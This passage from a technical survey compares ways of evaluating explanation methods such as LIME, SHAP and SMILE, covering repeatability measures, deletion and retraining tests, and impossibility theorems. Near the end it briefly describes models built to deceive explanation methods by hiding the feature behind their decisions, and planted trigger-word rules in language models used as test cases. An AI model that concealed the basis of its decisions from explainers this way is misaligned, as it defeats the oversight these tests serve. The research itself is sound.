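*Geo-SMILE*'s scores also refer to predictions averaged over the whole dataset, which can hide interactions. Suppose a model adds $100,000 to a house's price in one district only if the house has both a view and a garden, and in another district if it has either. With one such house in each district, the average premium is $100,000 with both features, $50,000 with one and nothing with neither. A linear surrogate fits these averages perfectly, but when fitted to either house alone, with the four feature combinations weighted equally, its $R^2$ is only 0.67.

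Dehghani chose Wasserstein distance for both prompts and responses in gSMILE partly because that combination had the highest $R^2$. But changing the output distance changes what the surrogate predicts, so the higher score may only mean that Wasserstein shifts are easier to predict than cosine shifts.

Patel's main experiment shows that fidelity can stay the same while an explanation changes. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult Income data, then rounded each person's age to the midpoint of one of three equal-width bands before passing it to the model. For the 120 people studied, LIME's coefficient for age typically moved about three times as much as it did between two runs on unchanged data, but LIME's median $R^2$ only went from 0.545 to 0.544.

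A high $R^2$ is evidence only that the surrogate predicts a particular quantity well for a particular kind of perturbation. If the surrogate is fitted to a classifier's responses to greyed-out photographs, a good fit does not show that it can predict responses to photographs altered in other ways.

### Measuring repeatability

Repeatability means that a second run of the same method on the same input and model gives the same explanation. Stability also covers small changes to the input. Papers use these words differently. *Geo-SMILE*, for example, calls agreement between runs "consistency" and uses "stability" only for changes to the study area.

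The Jaccard index compares two sets of top-ranked features:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

If two lists of five features have four in common, their Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores the order within each list, and it tends to be higher when there are fewer features to choose from. Any two lists of five features out of six score at least 0.67, even if they are chosen at random.

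Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole rankings, and is 1 when they agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over every pair of LIME runs. The measure can hide a change at the top of a long list. For example, swapping the first two of 30 features changes which feature ranks as most important, but the correlation is still 0.9996.

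Another option is the standard deviation of each coefficient over several random seeds. It is in the same units as the coefficient, so readers also need the coefficient's size to interpret it.

### Why LIME varies between runs

LIME draws new random perturbations in each run, so its coefficients vary like any estimate from a sample. When two features have similar effects, a small error can swap their ranks. LIME uses lasso to select the features it shows, so such an error can also change which features appear.

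In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient's record from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 perturbed inputs and picked five features. Only three features were picked in every run.

More perturbations make LIME's explanations more repeatable. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. It also gives a number of masks that guarantees a given accuracy. This bound grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width of the locality kernel, so halving $\nu$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. *GLIME* (2023) derives another bound, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Both bounds are sufficient rather than necessary, and LIME often converges with far fewer masks. They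 still reflect a real trade-off between locality and repeatability, because a narrower kernel gives most masks almost no weight and leaves less data for the fit.

Each mask also requires a query. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used LIME to explain why an image network recognised a Bernese mountain dog. A 20-second limit allowed about 100 masks, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different parts of the photograph.

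### S-LIME: draw more samples when the order is uncertain

S-LIME decides how many perturbations to use by testing whether the ranking would survive a new sample. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, always choosing the one most correlated with the error that remains. Before each choice, it compares the two leading candidates, whose estimated correlations are $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and accepts the leader only if

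$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of perturbations, $\hat s^2$ is the estimated variance of the difference for a single perturbation, and $Z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level. The factor of 2 is there because a repeated run would also have random error.

If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many perturbations it needs and starts again. For 95% confidence, the gap must be 1.645 in units of the square root above. If it is only 0.5, the number of perturbations must grow by a factor of $(1.645/0.5)^2$, or about 11. If two features have exactly equal effects, no number is enough, so Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit.

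The table shows the average Jaccard index between 20 runs for a breast-cancer record and a mathematical function with five variables. LIME used 1,000 perturbations and S-LIME up to 10,000.

| Features compared | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Function, LIME | Function, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
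| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row for the function is uninformative because a list of all five variables is always the same. The improvement was larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, 25 measurements at each of 24 times. On two patients, LIME scored between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME scored between 0.78 and 1.0 with up to 100,000 perturbations. Much of S-LIME's advantage comes from using more perturbations, and its contribution is a way to determine when they are needed.

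### BayLIME: mix in a fixed starting estimate

BayLIME reduces the variation by combining LIME's estimate with a prior, an estimate chosen before the run. For a single numerical feature and equal locality weights $w$, Zhao and colleagues show that the resulting coefficient is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta .$$

$\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ new perturbations, and $\alpha$ reflects how precise the new data are. The prior is weighted as if it came from $\lambda$ earlier observations. It can come from explanations of similar inputs, another explanation method or tests of the model. It can also be zero, which pulls every coefficient towards zero.

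Only $\hat\beta$ varies between runs, so a strong prior makes the result more repeatable whether or not the prior is right. If $\lambda=300$ and $\alpha w n=100$, the variation between runs falls to a quarter of LIME's. But if the prior is 0.8 and LIME's estimates centre on 0.2, BayLIME's estimates will then centre on 0.65. A good prior could improve the explanation, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but greater repeatability does not show that the prior is good.

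### SMILE's five-variable test

Aslansefat and colleagues tested SMILE on a slightly altered version of the function that Zhou and colleagues used:

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5x_4+5x_5 .$$

One study ran LIME, S-LIME, BayLIME, SHAP and SMILE 20 times each at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and compared the Jaccard indices. It concluded that LIME and S-LIME were somewhat unstable and the other three were stable.

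The alteration changes what the test measures. In the original function the coefficient of $x_4$ was 5.2, so $x_4$ mattered slightly more than $x_5$. Here both coefficients are 5, so the two variables tie for fourth place. A method that chose between them at random would have an average Jaccard index of 0.8 for its top four. To score 1, a method must break the tie the same way every time, and nothing in the function justifies doing so. S-LIME scored 1 throughout on the original function, so its instability here is consistent with what its own theory predicts for equal effects.

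SHAP can rank two variables in the same order on every run even when the order is arbitrary. At the test point, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are both 0.5, which is also their average if the variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their exact SHAP values are therefore both zero. In practice, SHAP calculates the averages from a sample of background records, which might give 0.49 for one variable and 0.52 for the other. If every run uses the same records, the sampling error is the same each time, and so is the ranking.

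The original test also shows that repeatability is different from correctness. Zhou and colleagues expected $x_1$ to rank above $x_2$, but the slopes at the test point are 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should rank higher. S-LIME's perfect score means that it made the same choice in every run, whichever choice that was.

### Geo-SMILE's seed and boundary tests

*Geo-SMILE* repeats each explanation with five seeds. In the location branch, the average standard deviation of a coefficient was 0.00036 crimes a month in Hull, 0.00019 in Chicago (in the logarithm of trips) and 0.0035 in Seattle (in the base-10 logarithm of price).

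One can check these figures by estimating how much the coefficients should vary. If each mask moves a share $p$ of the areas, the standard deviation should be roughly the surrogate's typical error divided by $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $n = 3{,}200$ is the number of masks used for the final fit. This gives 0.00034 for Hull and 0.00019 for Chicago, close to the reported values. For Seattle it gives 0.00008, about a fortieth of the reported value. The reported value also exceeds the spread of the average predictions that the surrogate has to fit, which is about 0.003. Ordinary sampling error cannot explain this. One possibility is that the grouping of house sales into 100 areas changed with the seed, so the same coefficient referred to different places in different runs.

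The boundary tests check whether an explanation changes when the study area grows slightly. In Hull, the researchers added one neighbouring area at a time in each compass direction and kept the model fixed. In Seattle and Chicago, they removed a small cluster of records near the edge, retrained the model and added the cluster back as a new area. None of the new areas in Hull or Seattle ranked among the 20 most sensitive.

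In Seattle, the rank correlation between the old and new orderings by size was at least 0.973, but the Jaccard index for the top 20 areas fell as low as 0.74, which means three of the 20 were replaced. A reader would notice that change on a map of the most sensitive places. The average top-20 index was 0.84 in Seattle, 0.87 in Chicago and 0.93 in Hull.

These numbers would be easier to interpret alongside the same measures for two runs with the same boundary but different seeds. *Geo-SMILE* reports only standard deviations for its seed tests, so some of the apparent effect of adding an area may be ordinary variation between runs.

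gSMILE's stability test has a similar problem. Dehghani added a meaningless symbol to the end of ten prompts and compared the word scores before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. The change could have come from the symbol, from the random choice of perturbed prompts or from randomness in the models' responses. Dehghani concludes that gSMILE is more stable than LIME, but the table of stability scores contains no results for LIME.

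### LIME and SHAP in recent studies

Patel first measured the variation between runs, then used it to judge other changes. The median rank correlation between two runs on the same person was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. LIME's score for age, as a share of all the scores in an explanation, varied about five times as much as SHAP's.

SHAP also used 60,000 altered records per explanation (1,500 combinations of features with 40 background records each), while LIME used 5,000. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so giving LIME 12 times as many queries would cut its variation by a factor of about 3.5, which would account for most of the difference.

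*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) also finds, on its own stability index, that LIME is less stable than SHAP. The scores depend on the model being explained. On a German credit dataset, LIME scored 0.79 when it explained a random forest but 0.64 when it explained LightGBM, another model built from decision trees. A comparison between explanation methods therefore needs to use the same model.

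SHAP is not always repeatable either. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a model confidently rejected. One run of SHAP gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three reasons. Another run on the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account and credit history.

SHAP was run five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background records. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed between two runs 43% of the time for one kind of neural network. The straight-line distance between the two lists of scores was never large by the study's standard, because several features had similar scores and small changes were enough to reorder them. Explanations sometimes changed between runs even when the predictions were confident.

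The background records, which fill in for missing features, probably explain why Patel found SHAP so much steadier than Hwang and colleagues did. Hwang and colleagues varied these records between repeats, which changes the quantity SHAP estimates as well as the random error in the estimate. Patel's repeats instead varied the combinations of features that SHAP sampled.

### A perfect score for a fixed list

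Suppose a method ignores the classifier and always lists the features in alphabetical order. Its Jaccard index is 1 for lists of any length, its rank correlation is 1 and its spread over seeds is zero. It gets these scores for every classifier, including one that uses only the last feature on the list.

A milder version of this happens in practice. Instead of sampling background records, SHAP users can summarise the dataset by a few typical records, using K-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They then compared the results with SHAP explanations that used the whole training set as background. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the K-means explanations were much further from these than the random-sample explanations were. The top three features differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only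 6% with random samples.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs LIME, SHAP and a third method 50 times on each input. It also runs a method that gives random scores, as a baseline for how badly an unstable method can do. A method that always returns the same list would be a useful second baseline, because it would show how well a method can do without learning anything about the model.

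Some uses still require repeatability. A bank that explains a loan refusal to an applicant should not give different reasons if it runs the same program again. An auditor comparing two models needs to know that their explanations differ more than explanations from two runs on one model.

Stability when the input changes is a more doubtful goal, because a faithful explanation sometimes has to change. The classifier in the previous section relies on the ruler whenever there is one, so adding a small ruler to a photograph should move the explanation from the lesion to the ruler. A method that kept highlighting the lesion would be more stable but would misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

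## Testing faithfulness by removing features

A more direct check than fit or repeatability is to remove the highlighted features from the input and see whether the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, propose two tests of this kind for heat maps of images. The deletion test has four steps.

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heat map.
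2. Set a batch of the top-ranked pixels to black and query the classifier.
3. Repeat with the next batch until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed, and find the area under the curve.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the area is

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2} .$$

A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

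In the two-part photograph from the first section, removing the ruler first lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and removing the lesion next leaves it at 0.1, giving an area of 0.3. Removing the lesion first gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and an area of 0.5, so the ranking with the ruler first does better. LIME's coefficients, the Shapley values and the output shifts all rank the ruler first, so all three get the same score, because deletion and insertion test only the order of the features, not the sizes of their scores.

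Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to compare their own method, RISE, with others on a ResNet50 network. On deletion, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and a sliding window that covers one square at a time 0.142. On insertion, the scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.662, in the same order. RISE did best on both tests, but it used 8,000 masked images per explanation while LIME used 1,000, so some of its lead may come from the extra queries.

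The deletion test replaces pixels with a plain fill instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings. The insertion test starts from a blurred image, because restoring pixels to a plain background is more likely to create false evidence. For example, an oval patch with sharp edges might look like a balloon.

### Infidelity

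Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure that does depend on the sizes of the scores:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb E_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr] .$$

The test subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input, and $\Phi$ is the list of scores. If the entries of $I$ are 1 for removed parts and 0 for kept ones, $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the total score of the removed parts. Infidelity is then the average squared difference between that total and the actual drop in the output, and zero is a perfect result.

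Removing the ruler from the two-part photograph lowers the output by 0.8, removing the lesion lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The table gives the infidelity of three explanations, each written as a pair of scores with the ruler's score first.

| Perturbations in the test | Output shifts (0.8, 0.4) | LIME (0.67, 0.27) | Shapley values (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part at a time | 0 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
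| Both parts together | 0.160 | 0.018 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.027 |

Yeh and colleagues prove that the best explanation depends on how the test changes the features. When the test removes one feature at a time, the best explanation scores each feature by removing it alone. When the test draws its masks with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, the best explanation is the Shapley values. When the test makes tiny changes to single features, the best explanation approaches the gradient.

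Yeh and colleagues count these results in favour of infidelity because the results bring many methods into one framework. But the results also mean that infidelity cannot rank methods until someone has chosen the perturbations. The best defence of the measure is that users should choose perturbations based on what they want to know. For example, a clinic that plans to stop including rulers in its photographs of moles should test removing only the rulers. For images in general, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, since removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

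### Circular tests

Deletion tests can be circular in the same way. If a method scores each part by how much removing it shifts the output, its top-ranked part is the one whose removal shifts it most. When the deletion test removes parts the same way and measures the shift with the same distance, no other method can do better on the first step. This follows from the definitions, so it is not evidence that the explanation is good.

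Output-shift attribution's advantage may not last beyond the first removal. Suppose the output is 0.9 when A or B is present, plus 0.1 when C is present. Removing A alone or B alone changes nothing, and removing C lowers the output by 0.1, so output-shift attribution ranks C first. Removing C, then A and B, gives a deletion curve of 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0, with an area of 0.77. Removing A, B and C in that order gives 1, 1, 0.1, 0, with an area of only 0.53.

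The comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues is partly circular too. RISE blacks out random regions of the image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is kept. The deletion test also blacks out regions, so a method that had learned from grey or blurred regions would be measuring the effect of a slightly different change from the one used in the test.

The reference value can even reverse the ranking of two methods. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses an example in which the outcome includes the sum $X_1+X_2$, where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. For a record with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=2$, a method that compares each value with zero scores the features 1 and 2, while one that compares each value with its average scores them 1 and 0. If the deletion test fills in zeros, removing $X_2$ causes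 the larger drop, so the first method scores better. If it fills in averages, removing $X_2$ changes nothing, so the second method scores better.

A fairer comparison would use several kinds of removal, including some that no method relies on to build its explanations. If one method still comes first, the result is much harder to attribute to a match between that method and the test.

### Inputs unlike the training data

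The altered inputs may look like nothing the classifier has seen, a more basic problem that changing the fill does not solve. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is enough to separate the classes, but where there are no training points, the classifier's boundary depends on accidents of training, such as its random starting values. Setting every vertical coordinate to zero moves one class across this arbitrary part of the boundary, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. By this test, the vertical coordinate would then count as the important one.

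Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet50 network's accuracy fell from 76.7% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for classification, so the unfamiliar appearance of the altered images was a major reason for the original network's drop in accuracy.

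A classifier's response to a strange image is part of its behaviour, but a dermatologist usually wants to know how it responds to real photographs. The early steps of a deletion curve are more informative for that purpose than the later ones, because the image has changed less.

Qin and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to train a second network to reconstruct a realistic image from the remaining features and then give that image to the original classifier. This still tests the original classifier, but the result also depends on the second network. If rulers usually appear beside wide lesions, the second network might restore a ruler that the test had removed.

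### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by retraining, in a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share $t$ of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
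4. Repeat the training five times, and repeat the whole procedure for several values of $t$ from 10% to 90%.

An explanation scores better when the new networks are less accurate. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, which required training 1,350 networks. They also included a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the classifier. The three basic methods they tested, all gradient-based, did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a gradient map did much better.

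Retraining has the disadvantage of replacing the model under study. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explanation identifies the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may have carried the same information.

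Their own test on artificial data shows how far the two models can differ. Each record has 16 features, generated by

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0 .$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are random, and $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal $z$. Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, a ranking they regard as the worst possible. The accuracy of the original least-squares model fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that ROAR, unlike the test without retraining, correctly identified a bad ranking.

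But the noise $\eta$ is in all 16 features. A least-squares model gives the 12 noise features nonzero coefficients because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. Removing them lowers the original model's accuracy because it relied on them for this subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features, which contain different mixtures of signal and noise. In this example, the test without retraining is better for judging which features the original model uses, while ROAR is better for judging what information the data contain.

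*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. If one model relies more on feature A and another more on feature B, a ranking that orders the two features must either differ between the models or be wrong for one of the models. This does not rule out explaining a single fixed model, but it is a reason not to judge that explanation by retraining, since the retrained model may rely on different features.

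### Improving a score without using the model

Even as a measure of what the data contain, ROAR can be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an explanation can get a better ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. Their proof uses inputs with two random bits, where the correct label is the first bit. Suppose a poor classifier relies on the second bit. A faithful explanation ranks the second bit as most important, but a model retrained without that bit is still perfect because it can use the first. An explanation that always ranks the first bit as most important, whatever the classifier does, gets a better score because removing that bit reduces the retrained model's accuracy to chance.

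In work presented at a 2026 workshop, they then tested whether something similar happens with real images. They either blurred finished heat maps or spread each high value over its neighbours. Neither operation uses the classifier or the photograph, so neither can add information about the classifier. They compared the altered maps with the originals on three datasets, for nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels, averaging five runs each time.

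| Test | Blurring improved the score | Spreading high values improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 comparisons | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD, a variant of ROAR | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent, but the direction is very consistent. This is probably because removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out solid patches, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

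*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the same effect. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than the method the paper proposed, and smoothing the proposed method's maps brought its performance level with theirs. A comparison should therefore include random maps as smooth as the maps under test, because a map that does no better than these provides no evidence about the classifier.

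Retraining can also distort scores in the opposite direction. The new network can detect which pixels are missing, and the shape of the gap may identify the class. If an explanation outlines a handwritten 7, removing the outlined pixels leaves a gap in the shape of a 7. The retrained network can then stay accurate, so a precise explanation gets a poor score. Qin and colleagues show an extreme case of this leak, in which one network learned to pick a single pixel and another learned to predict the class from it. The pair reached 72% accuracy even though the pixel came from an irrelevant part of the image, because the first network encoded the class in the pixel's position. Filling gaps with averages of the neighbouring pixels makes their shape harder to detect, but Qin and colleagues note that this does not work when very few pixels remain.

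### What query access allows

Someone who can only query a classifier can run deletion, insertion and infidelity tests, but not ROAR, which also needs the training data and the means to train new networks of the same design.

| Test | What it requires | Are queries to the model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | a ranking of the features | yes |
| Infidelity | a score for each feature and a choice of perturbations | yes |
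| ROAR | labelled training data, an explanation for every image and many training runs | no |
| Weight randomisation | the network's weights | no |

Weight randomisation replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. But comparing heat maps can miss real differences. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats certain explanations as distributions over paths from the output back to the input. The Hellinger distance between these distributions separated trained networks from randomised ones even where their heat maps looked alike.

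Black-box methods accept any function that returns probabilities, so a user can run a simpler version of this check. The user gives the method another classifier, or an artificial function that ignores the image, and sees whether the explanation changes. This would detect the method from the previous section that always returns the same list, but an explanation that changes could still be wrong.

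### When the tests disagree

Deletion and insertion often rank methods differently. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), RISE beat the paper's own method on insertion for one network, 0.546 to 0.370. The paper argues that insertion is less relevant than deletion because it explores images close to an artificial starting point rather than the original. Novello and colleagues argue the same, and their method also loses to RISE on insertion, so neither paper is neutral. But the argument has some force, because both scores depend heavily on their first few steps, and deletion's first steps use images that are still close to the photograph.

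Scores also depend on the sharpness of the map. Novello and colleagues changed the number of patches in their method and found that finer grids improved deletion while coarser grids improved insertion. Deletion removes the few decisive patches sooner when the map is sharp, whereas insertion restores more of the surrounding evidence when the map is spread out. Changing one setting can therefore raise a method's rank on one test and lower it on the other.

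Scores from different papers are not comparable. Petsiuk and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.662 for the sliding window, not far behind RISE. In the 2021 paper, a method that also covers one patch at a time scored between 0.115 and 0.154 and did worse than a random ranking on three of four networks. Insertion scores depend on the image the test starts from, among other settings. Novello and colleagues start from a black image, while Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred one.

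### An impossibility result

Removing a feature compares its present value with a reference value, which may be far away. The result may give no information about small changes, which a patient or loan applicant often wants to know about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods have this limitation.

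Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its feature scores and a base value add up to the prediction. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the reference data lie outside the small range of interest. It further assumes that the model could be any function in a rich family, including functions that behave in a specified way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition.

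Now suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour inside the range, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

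Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee more.

For example, a patient's mole is 7 mm wide, the reference value is 4 mm, and two classifiers use only the width. Their outputs change linearly between the values in the table.

| Width | 4 mm | 6.5 mm | 7 mm | 7.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
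| Classifier B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the width a score of $0.6-0.2=0.4$ for both classifier A and classifier B. But if the mole becomes slightly wider, the probability of "malignant" rises under A and falls under B. The proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

The gradient does distinguish the two, since it is 0.2 per millimetre for A and −0.2 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can detect without error whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It is no use for larger changes, because it does not show that both outputs fall to 0.2 at 4 mm.

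The theorem does not cover LIME and most of the other methods in the earlier sections, because their scores need not add up to the prediction, but these methods can still fail to distinguish A from B. The image versions of LIME and SMILE only keep or replace each part of the input, and if width were such a part, they would give it a score of 0.4 for both classifiers. The output shift would also be 0.4 for both, and a deletion test that replaced the width with 4 mm would produce the same curve. The versions for numerical data sample values around the input, so they can distinguish A from B if most of their samples stay between 6.5 and 7.5 mm.

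The theorem doesn't establish how often the scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 examples per network. They tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The main results used changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, plain gradients and averaged gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to guessing.

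A score of 0.4 correctly measures how far the prediction is from the prediction at 4 mm, but it does not show what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For the mole, two queries, at 6.5 and 7.5 mm, are enough to tell A from B. Testing many features together takes far more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can alter the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

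### gSMILE's faithfulness score

Dehghani and colleagues score gSMILE's faithfulness without a removal test. In ten prompts, they marked the words they considered important, such as "meaning" and "life". They then measured how well gSMILE's heat maps matched these keywords for three language models. One of the measures, AUROC, is the chance that a keyword scores higher than a non-keyword. Finally, they correlated the results with the models' published benchmark accuracy and called the correlation faithfulness.

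| Model | Published accuracy | AUROC of gSMILE's heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.88 |

The correlation is 0.994 for AUROC and about 0.80 for each of two other measures of agreement with the keywords. These numbers come from three models, two of which have the same AUROC. Three pairs of values drawn from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities will have a correlation, positive or negative, at least as strong as 0.80 about 40% of the time and at least as strong as 0.994 about 7% of the time.

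Even with more models, this correlation would not test faithfulness. Agreement with the chosen keywords measures plausibility, and benchmark accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly. Neither shows whether the highlighted words affected the response. A method that never queried the models could achieve a correlation of 1 by looking up their published accuracy and highlighting more of the keywords for the more accurate ones. Conversely, if Claude's response depended mainly on the word "What", a faithful heat map would highlight that word, which would lower Claude's AUROC and probably the correlation too.

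One could test whether a gSMILE heat map is faithful using only queries to the model. The test would remove the words that gSMILE ranks highest, remove the same number of random words from other copies of the prompt, and sample several responses to each version. If the heat map is faithful, removing the top-ranked words should change the responses more than removing random ones. Because gSMILE computes its scores by altering words and measuring Word Mover's Distance, the test should use a different measure, such as how often the answer changes on short-answer questions.

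## Checking explanations against a known or human answer

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model's response to further perturbations. Researchers can also compare it with an answer key, a set of features already identified as important. The key comes from a rule they planted in the model, the outline of an object in an image, or a person's judgement of which features matter.

Only comparing an explanation with a planted rule tests faithfulness directly. Agreement with a person's judgement measures plausibility, and an object's outline shows only where the object is.

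### Planting a rule in the model

Aslansefat and colleagues tested SMILE on a model with a deliberate racial bias. SMILE, LIME and SHAP all gave race the highest score. SMILE also gave small scores to the other features, which Aslansefat and colleagues attribute to its local perturbations. A test like this can expose a badly broken method, but all three passed, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

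Their next test was harder. Some models are built to mislead explanation methods into highlighting a harmless feature instead of the one behind the decisions. For one such model, Aslansefat and colleagues measured the share of all attribution that went to an unrelated feature $u$:

$$\frac{|s_u|}{\sum_i |s_i|} .$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$. A share of 0 means the method resisted the deception, and 1 means the deception worked completely. LIME's share was 0.996, SMILE's was 0.321 and SHAP's was 0.249, so SMILE did far better than LIME and slightly worse than SHAP. Aslansefat and colleagues call SHAP the most resilient when they give these figures, but they write in their summary of SMILE's capabilities that SMILE performed better than both LIME and SHAP.

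The gap between SMILE and SHAP could be ordinary variation between runs, because there is only one score per method, from one model. The measure also ignores where the rest of the attribution goes, so a method that gave all its attribution to another irrelevant feature would get a perfect score of 0.

Delaunay (2026) ran a larger test in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, using language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, as a classifier does. Each model read a routine medical note and judged how urgent the case was. The instructions contained a planted rule, such as answering "immediate" if the note contained the word "velvet". These code words have no medical meaning, so a model would have little reason to respond to them without the rule.

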